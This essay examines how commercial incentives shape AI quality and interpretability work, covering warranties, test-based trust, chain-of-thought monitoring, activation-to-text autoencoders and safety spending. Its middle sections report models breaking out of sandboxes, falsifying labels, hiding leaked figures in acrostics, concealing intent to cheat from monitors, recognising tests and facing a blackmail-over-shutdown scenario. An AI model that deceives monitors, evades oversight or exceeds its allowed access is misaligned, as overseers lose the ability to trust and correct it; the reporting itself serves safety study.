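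This version of the model also provides a good argument for leaving disclosure voluntary. A company that measures its quality can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, so it earns 59 on average, compared with 41 if it never measures. If the law forced it to publish whatever it found, it would earn 50 on average whether or not it measured, so it would have no reason to measure. But this assumes that the company can't fix the faults it finds. If it can, it still has a reason to measure when disclosure is mandatory.

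Buyers' attention is also limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a seller could report. The seller reports the most favourable ones, and a careful buyer assumes that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. Few buyers of Claude Fable 5 will have read its long system card closely enough to notice what was missing. Grossman adds that some product faults are so obscure that a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask".

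A company may not know which results would please its audience, and *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that silence can then be the safest choice. For example, a model that refuses many biology questions might reassure a government department but annoy a drug company.

### Paying for failures

Grossman argues that when nobody can check a company's claims about quality, the company can offer a warranty. A car buyer may not be able to tell how well a manufacturer built an engine, but anyone can see when it breaks down. By promising to pay for breakdowns, a company reveals the quality of its product, because the promise is expensive only if the product is bad.

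A warranty could work for a model that its maker can't explain. Suppose a mistaken deletion by an agent does $10,000 of damage. If this happens once in 10,000 tasks, a full warranty costs the company $1 per task, and if it happens once in 1,000 tasks, the cost is $10. The company with the more reliable agent can offer the warranty at a price that the other can't match, and neither has to explain its model's weights or activations.

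Grossman assumes, however, that the customer's behaviour does not affect the chance of failure. Customers of AI agents write the instructions, choose which files the agent can access and decide whether to keep backups. A company that covered every loss would encourage carelessness, and if it excluded careless customers, it would have to argue about each case. Grossman himself was surprised that sellers did not offer warranties more often.

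Liability resembles a mandatory warranty, and it can also protect people who never bought the product. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents. The best known was a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter requirements, adopted since that July breach, that slow its releases.

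The lawsuit contains only allegations, but the threat of cases like this should make companies more careful. That threat works best when someone notices the harm, can trace it to a particular model and can put a price on it. Opaque models make harm harder to trace, and no company can pay more in damages than it owns.

### Lemons and faults that nobody finds

When sellers can't credibly show quality, the good ones may leave the market. George Akerlof described this in his 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"*, named after American slang for bad used cars. Suppose cars range evenly in value from 0 to 100 for their owners, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car should change hands. But at a price of 60, only owners whose cars are worth 60 or less will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 30 to its owner and 45 to a buyer, who won't pay 60 for it. No cars are sold at any other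 price either, because the average car on offer is always worth three-quarters of the price to a buyer.

The market for AI has not collapsed, because buyers can see much of what they are paying for. Akerlof's argument applies to the qualities they can't see. If two models write equally good code but only one reliably discloses when it copied an answer, a buyer who can't tell them apart will not pay more for that model, so the company that spent money on honesty has higher costs and the same price.

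In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but some products, which economists call credence goods, are hard to judge even after use. A patient who recovers after an operation may never know whether it was necessary. AI models produce many results of this kind, such as a legal memo that omits a relevant case or a program with a security hole that no attacker has found yet. Customers cannot punish a seller for faults they never discover, even if they would stay loyal to an honest one.

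Defenders of the market can reply that a large customer may notice faults that a smaller one would miss. A bank could hire experts to check a sample of 5,000 memos and share the findings with other banks. This would help with omissions that an expert can recognise, but less with a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test.

### Effort moves to what buyers can see

A company chooses how to divide its effort between many kinds of quality. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this kind of choice in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. In one of their examples, a teacher's pay depends on test scores. Because the teacher has limited time, a bigger bonus leads to more practice for the test and less encouragement of curiosity. They found that when an important task is hard to measure, paying a fixed salary can be better than rewarding only what is measurable.

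An AI company faces much the same choice, except that no one can put it on a fixed salary. Suppose it has 100 researchers to divide between visible and hidden quality, and the benefit of each kind grows with the square root of the number of researchers working on it. If customers valued both equally and could see both, the company would earn most with 50 researchers on each. If customers notice only half the benefit of the hidden work, it earns most with 80 on visible quality and 20 on hidden. If stronger competition then doubles the return on visible quality, the split becomes about 94 to 6.

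The numbers are invented, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on them. A company with a closed design process will invest in quality that buyers can see and underinvest in quality they can't. Competition may increase its total spending on quality and still make this imbalance worse.

Anthropic made Claude Haiku 5.5 far more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, although ordinary users would hardly notice. This seems to contradict the claim that companies neglect quality buyers can't see. But Anthropic also published the benchmark results, and a benchmark lets buyers compare models on a quality they couldn't otherwise see. Neglect should therefore be worst where no accepted measure exists. Explainability is one such area, because researchers have no agreed way to test whether a model's explanation of its own answer is true.

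Companies also have motives other than profit. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, workers may do some unrewarded work because they like it, and many AI researchers care about safety. This makes the prediction less bleak, provided staff keep enough influence to protect work that earns nothing.

### Companies that pay to look inside models

Some companies are willing to pay for interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Its platform lets customers examine and adjust the internal workings of their models. One early user, the Arc Institute, applied Goodfire's tools to Evo 2, its model of DNA, and said they had helped it extract new biological concepts. In February 2026, Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according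 to PR Newswire's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation*.

In the summer of 2026, a senior OpenAI manager proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or working with it in some other way, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays reporting by The Information. Sam Altman took part in the talks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that he was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

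Goodfire's managers turned down an offer to buy the company because they thought it could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. The offer was large, at about a fifth of the annual revenue reported for OpenAI that March.

In November, OpenAI signed an agreement that brings Goodfire's researchers into the company. They will use interpretability for debugging, examining internal signals while a model trains, looking for unwanted behaviour that ordinary monitoring misses, and helping OpenAI's staff correct it. If this works, a company can catch a fault during training instead of after launch, when the repair may mean withdrawing a product. Understanding a model would then save time, contrary to the race model's assumption that every precaution slows a company down.

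Critics point out that OpenAI began the talks while it was investigating safety incidents inside and outside the company, so the demand followed visible failures, as the multitask argument predicts. They add that Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was only $1 million, or 2% of the 2025 round, and that Arc wanted to learn about biology, not to check a commercial product for hidden faults.

The results may also stay private, because Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of what it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the extra help with interpretability but writes that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Contract work can improve a model, but it gives buyers no new way to compare that model with a rival's.

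When one company buys the maker of a tool for improving models, others can lose access to it. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy Neptune, whose software helps researchers find where a model needs improvement, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI tooling provider Neptune to enhance its model training workflows* (2025). Neptune's tools track the progress of training and do not explain a model's answers. Other AI companies also used them, and The American Bazaar reported that Neptune would wind down its services to outside customers within months.

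## The case that quality can be tested without being explained

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and after half a century of prescribing lithium, they still aren't certain why it steadies patients' moods. They relied on both drugs because patients got better. If tests can justify trust in an AI model in the same way, a company that neglects interpretability may still sell a good product, and it matters much less if commercial pressure crowds out interpretability work.

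### Medicines without a known mechanism

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where people understand causes poorly, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. He was writing about AI systems that diagnose disease or predict how patients will fare. Some critics wanted doctors to avoid any system that could not justify its advice, and London replied that doctors often can't justify theirs in that way either.

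Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible, because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop cancer from returning. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, hoping it would protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

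London therefore wanted regulators to limit an AI system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be accurate. Developers would try it on several datasets and compare it with ordinary care in a trial, and someone would keep checking it afterwards. London called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because a doctor who picks a less accurate system for being easier to understand will miss illnesses the other would have caught.

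One of London's examples can support either side. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as safer than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London thought the network had correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the remedy was to test a system on the exact decision it will be used for. But the network would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because the test patients with asthma had received intensive care too. Somebody has to suspect a fault before designing a test for it, and looking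 inside a model is one way to find signs of a fault.

The rarer a fault is, the more tests are needed to detect it. If a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, the chance that it completes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that an agent wrongly deletes files less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tasks with no wrong deletions.

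Frontier developers can test on that scale. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, without explaining any of the model's weights. It replayed the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work, while another model simulated the computer's responses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's monitor flagged 34 cases in which Astra did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated workplaces designed to invite mistakes, the rate of destructive actions fell from 2.9% to 0.0%.

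London's conditions are harder to meet for a language model than for a program that reads scans. Companies sell the same model for legal research, bookkeeping and running other software, so nobody can test it on every decision it will make. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. An agent that edits files while its user is away is closer to the autonomous kind.

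### A short rule and a secret score

London's argument is strongest when the opaque system really is more accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that people assume this greater accuracy too readily. Her main evidence comes from tabular data, where each column already means something, such as age or income. On such data, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones once an analyst has prepared the data properly. A readable model also helps with that preparation, because the analyst can see from its mistakes what is wrong with the data.

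Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate recidivism, the chance that a person will offend again. Its formula is secret, and it can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin compares it with a rule that a free algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

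- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and it is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. A defendant can check the rule in a few seconds, whereas a typing error among 130 inputs to a secret formula could go unnoticed.

Each method is right only about two times in three. They may tie because the records contain little information about who will be arrested, which would leave no extra patterns for a complicated model to detect.

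Rudin also explains why courts buy the complicated version. A company can charge for a secret formula, but nobody would pay for a three-line rule that a judge could memorise, so the company has no reason to look for one. It may also suffer no harm when a prediction is wrong. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, and that high-stakes decisions probably never need a black box. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US government's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. By Rudin's account, that model reported good air quality while people were finding ash on their cars.

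She also objects to black boxes that come with an explanation. If the explanation matched the model in every case, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which.

### What a readable language model costs

Much of Rudin's argument does not carry over to large language models, because text does not come sorted into columns and nobody has found a short rule for drafting a contract or repairing a program. The argument still applies in full when someone uses a language model for a job that a simple rule could do. A bank that asks a chatbot to score loan applicants from a table of incomes and debts should probably use a scorecard instead.

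Researchers have tried to design language models that are easier to interpret. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They could then trace all the connections behind a simple skill, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. But these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the team could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards.

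If training cost 100 times as much, a $100 million run would cost $10 billion, and every customer would face higher running costs. A company that built its main product this way would soon have few customers. Competition may only slow research into ordinary models, but for now it rules out selling a frontier model designed to be readable. Unlike COMPAS, GPT-6 Astra has no free rival that is just as accurate.

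### When a model recognises the test

A drug acts the same way in a trial as it does at home, but a language model may behave differently in a test because it can detect that it is being evaluated. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has become more common in recent models.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a weakened sandbox, a computer environment meant to be sealed off. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, its more restricted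 version. The low score could mean that the model is more careful, or that it recognised more of the tests. Opus 5.5 scored almost as low, at 3.3%, and voiced suspicion less often, which is some evidence that the improvement is real. Anthropic rated the risk as low but acknowledged that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Because Astra mentioned being tested so often and the testing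 time was short, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were little evidence about the model in either direction.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention internet access, Astra went after outside targets, in some cases writing malicious code for other people's software or inventing identities to deceive the software's developers. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often raised the possibility that everything was simulated, which it was. If Astra attacks only when it correctly reaches that conclusion, the test overstates the danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly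 described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting out of bounds.

Developers mostly detect this awareness by searching the chain of thought for it. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of awareness 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%. After removing those cases, OpenAI still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra. This is a sensible check, but it only removes cases where the awareness appears in the chain of thought.

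Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can keep behaving differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. They trained models to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in settings that looked like tests. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until they could detect no mention of a test. The main model still used type hints more in the test-like settings, by 7%, and a smaller model did so by 65.3%. The researchers trained this habit in deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common it is in commercial products.

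The number of such remarks can also rise for other reasons. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the rise to more refusals and to how the model worded them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that developers overstate how reliable their alignment assessments are. One reason it gave is that models probably recognise tests of whether they can misbehave covertly, and could fail them on purpose.

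### Reasoning that monitors can read

The chain of thought has been the main substitute for a real explanation of how a model works. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's reasoning during programming tasks, which caught far more cheating than monitoring its actions alone. They then used the monitor in training to penalise the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved the model, but with too much, it kept cheating and no longer stated its intention in its reasoning.

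Baker and colleagues advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if their models perform somewhat worse as a result, and called this loss of performance a "monitorability tax". Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described another version of the tax later that year. Models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall.

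Guan's team also followed two OpenAI models through training and found that monitorability fell only slightly on average. On some tasks that needed little reasoning, though, the chain of thought became shorter and harder to monitor. GPT-6 Astra has the same problem on a larger scale.

OpenAI measures a model's monitorability by showing part of its record to a second model, the monitor, and asking what the first model did. The score is based on the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none.

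OpenAI found that monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most reasoning lengths. Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and much of the gap closed when both models reasoned at length. The gap did not close in two of the tests. One of these used health questions that included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers even though its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion.

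Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, which seems to favour judging a model by its behaviour, but the improvement was real in only some tests. In those, Astra more often disclosed in its final answers what had influenced them. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it was worse at hiding them. Sol had hidden them in acrostics and captions, while Astra put them in conspicuous blocks of code. OpenAI also points out that actions alone can't show whether a model did poorly on a test deliberately or because the task was too hard.

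Astra also has much more control over its reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow arbitrary rules while they reasoned, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. Astra could also write out reasoning about one question while answering another. A model that can control its reasoning on request might also be able to do so to mislead a monitor, although OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside ordinary, unrelated text.

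OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it respected safety and security restrictions better than Sol in tests. Some of those tests relied on the model's chain of thought, which had become a weaker source of evidence. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor used the chain of thought to judge misbehaviour, so flags may have fallen from 73 to 34 partly because the reasoning revealed less. The results from simulated workplaces are stronger evidence because they are based on what happened to the files, messages and money.

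Commercial pressure works against readable reasoning. Customers have to wait for a long chain of thought and often pay for it, so a model that reaches the same answer in fewer words is a better product in every way they can see. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning had grown, and it did not blame competition. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an outside commentary, predicts that monitoring models by reading their reasoning will very probably stop working in about a year. Anthropic's models are moving in a similar direction. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that Mythos 5.2 is better at acting covertly than earlier models, though he tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low.

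### Turning activations into words

When a model writes down less of its reasoning, developers can look at its activations instead. In May 2026, Anthropic published a way to translate them into English, called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it as follows:

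1. The model under study reads some text. The researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives that activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation.
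4. The training program measures the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make it small.

A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the natural variation among activations. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. After training, scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

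That score doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early attempts, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their scores went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to come from the words' ordinary meaning.

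The descriptions also have some connection to what the model does next. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words throughout the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and pushed the model in the direction of the change. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

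The method has already helped to fix a product. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Ordinary testing revealed the fault but not its cause. The descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language well before the model switched to it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

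### Unspoken suspicion and a hidden motive

Anthropic used these descriptions to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but had not written this down. In one test, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, so it has a chance to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

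For a wider comparison, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. The rate was 16% in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never voiced suspicion there. It was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and under 1% in real conversations on Claude's website. Ten of 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the written reasoning contained no sign of awareness.

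Nobody can directly observe whether a model has recognised a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. It rose when they strengthened the internal signals associated with being tested and fell when they weakened them. Rewriting the test questions to look more like real requests also tended to lower it. This is good evidence that the measure tracks something real, but the percentages are not reliable in themselves. The choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary, and in the blackmail test the method detected less awareness than appeared in the model's written reasoning.

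The 26% on the programming benchmark is less worrying than the 16% on destructive actions. A model still has to solve the programming problems even if it recognises the benchmark, but if it recognises a safety test, it may leave alone files that it would delete elsewhere.

The researchers also tried the method in an auditing game, where an investigator has to find out what is wrong with a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a made-up study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that grade AI answers during training, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide this. The investigator, another AI model, won if it discovered that the model's odd behaviours were all attempts to exploit these biases.

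Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Earlier methods had needed the incriminating training data for this task. The investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts, on a small model with a fault that its makers had planted. Investigators who could search the early training data found the incriminating documents almost at once and gained nothing from the autoencoders' descriptions.

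The most serious limit is that the descriptions can be false. The verbalizer sometimes adds details that are not in the text, such as a phrase about wearing a white jacket. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes that recur across many tokens and confirm them with other methods before trusting them. Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes also applies to their tool, because one opaque network is describing another and may add its own conclusions. The tool may also miss information that a model cannot put into words. Anthropic released the tool's code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders can repeat the method on those models but can't reproduce the results on Claude.

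The other obstacle is the amount of text the verbalizer has to generate. It writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token session could produce around five million tokens. The researchers consider a full reading impractical for sessions longer than about 10,000 tokens, and many of the sessions they audit are longer, so they have to choose which passages to read.

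## How much frontier companies spend on understanding their models

If competition crowds out work on understanding models, the effect should be visible in how companies divide their computing power and staff. No frontier developer appears to publish what it spends on interpretability. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety during one week in July 2026.

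### What Anthropic's 6% includes

The figure is one of a set of measures that Anthropic published on September 17. The others cover how much of the company's research is done by AI and how well Anthropic oversees its agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the sample week ran from July 13 to July 20.

The 6% is a share of research computing, so it leaves out the machines that serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that puts 64% of all its computing into making models more capable and 4% into other research, such as safety. The rest serves customers, runs safeguards or sits idle. That 4% of all computing is about 6% of research computing (4 ÷ 68).

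The safety share was higher, at about 12%, in the research that AI systems carry out themselves. If this research used a quarter of Anthropic's research computing, it would account for half of the overall 6%, and the remaining research would devote only 4% of its computing to safety. Large training runs may explain the gap, since they use enormous amounts of computing and mainly make models more capable.

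Some research makes a model both safer and more useful. Anthropic counted work that served both aims equally as capability work, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Finding out why Claude answered English questions in Russian, for example, taught researchers about the model and fixed a product. If the two aims weighed equally, that work was left out of the 6% of research computing counted as safety work. If such projects used another 10% of research computing that week, including them would have raised the figure to 16%.

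*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for limiting how much computing companies use to make models more capable. The definition is strict, accepting that some harmless work will count as capability research so that real capability research doesn't escape the limit. This is reasonable, because a company that wants to look careful can relabel its work, and outsiders would struggle to object. The definition also treats activities that need little computing as negligible. That is sensible for slowing AI progress, but it makes the definition a poor guide to interpretability, where much of the cost can be people's time.

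Suppose a company has 500 researchers, 100 of them in safety, and the safety researchers use 6% of the computing power. A fifth of the researchers then work on safety, and each uses about a quarter as much computing power as each of the other researchers. A reader who saw only the 6% would badly underestimate the company's safety effort.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents relies far more on automated review than on human review. Mint reports that an automated system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, while people look at about 50 of the most serious. Doubling the number that people read would hardly change a computing budget, but it would require staff who can judge what an agent was doing.

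The 6% of research computing that Anthropic reports using for safety also covers more than interpretability. It includes testing for dangerous abilities, training models to behave well and building monitors, and the published figure does not separate these. If interpretability used a fifth of the safety computing, that would be 1.2% of all research computing.

Data from a single week can't show whether competition is reducing safety work's share of research computing. The share can also fall without any cuts. If safety work stays the same and all other research computing doubles, 6% becomes about 3%. A small share of a large budget can still be a lot of money. At a company that spent $10 billion a year on research computing, 6% would be $600 million, four times what Goodfire raised in its February 2026 round.

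Anthropic plans to publish these figures regularly and to let outside evaluators monitor them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress. This suggests that competition affects how Anthropic works, though the remark applies to all its measures and Anthropic does not estimate the size of the shift.

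The November staff moves may have changed the situation since July. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, most of the first few dozen people came from the teams that train Claude and run it for users, and the larger group of more than 100 includes some senior technical leaders. The share of computing used to study models would barely reflect these people's move away from product work. But many of the projects they joined concern security and safeguards, and work such as protecting a model's weights from hackers does not explain how the model works.

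### OpenAI's 20% and the missing figures elsewhere

Anthropic asked other developers to report the same measures using a public method so that people could compare companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

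In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and its plan included automated searches for worrying mechanisms inside models.

That last condition made the pledge smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's capacity tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.7% of its capacity three years later. The pledge also covered the whole problem of controlling advanced AI, so it isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's figure.

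OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when Sutskever and Leike left the company. The remaining members moved to other teams. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

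This is the clearest known case of crowding out at a frontier developer. The company had set a figure for computing, but by these accounts the researchers did not get what they asked for. However, Fortune's sources were anonymous, and Leike had just resigned in frustration. Their accounts also concern safety research in general, so they don't show how much computing interpretability research lost.

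### What companies publish about safety

Published papers are another, rougher guide to what companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability, 383 from companies and 795 from universities.

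Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper in proportion to the number of authors from each institution. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half the paper. By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. If product launches simply crowded out this research, we would expect the universities' share to be higher, since they have no products to launch.

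The companies' safety papers concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them before release. Far fewer dealt with what happens once people use a product. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas of high risk, such as "clinician" or "misinformation", and found these counts in the companies' 1,527 author-adjusted papers:

| Area | Company papers |
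|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 |
| Medicine | 9 |
| Finance | 9 |
| Misinformation | 8 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 7 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 |
| Copyright | 2 |

Counting each paper only once, 67 papers, or about 4% of the companies' output, covered at least one of these areas. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots, although lawsuits had already raised both.

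Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to commercial incentives, because a company that documents harm from its own product gives evidence to regulators and to people who might sue. They also blame the view that the danger lies in the model itself and that future catastrophes are the main concern. Their comparison suggests another cause, because the universities had nothing to sell but still devoted only 6% of their papers to the same areas. Academics often can't get records of how people use commercial products, which makes those areas hard for them to study.

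The counts are better evidence of what companies publish than of what they spend. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and the sample leaves out system cards and research that companies never publish. It also ends in March 2025, before much of the growth in agents. Still, companies published a good deal about making models behave well in tests and very little about harms in use that could embarrass them, which fits the earlier argument that effort moves towards some kinds of quality and away from others.

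### Google DeepMind gives up on complete explanations

A company can also keep its interpretability budget but spend it on different work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced such a change on December 1, 2025, about seven months after Amodei had urged the company to put more resources into the field. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would now look for partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems.

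Much of their disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, a method for splitting activations into readable features. The autoencoder tries to rebuild an activation, x, by adding together a few directions from a very large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is a direction that the autoencoder learns during training, and each f is a strength of zero or more. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes most strengths to zero, so only a handful of features describe any one activation. Researchers then read the texts that switch a feature on and try to name the feature. The 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet came from this method.

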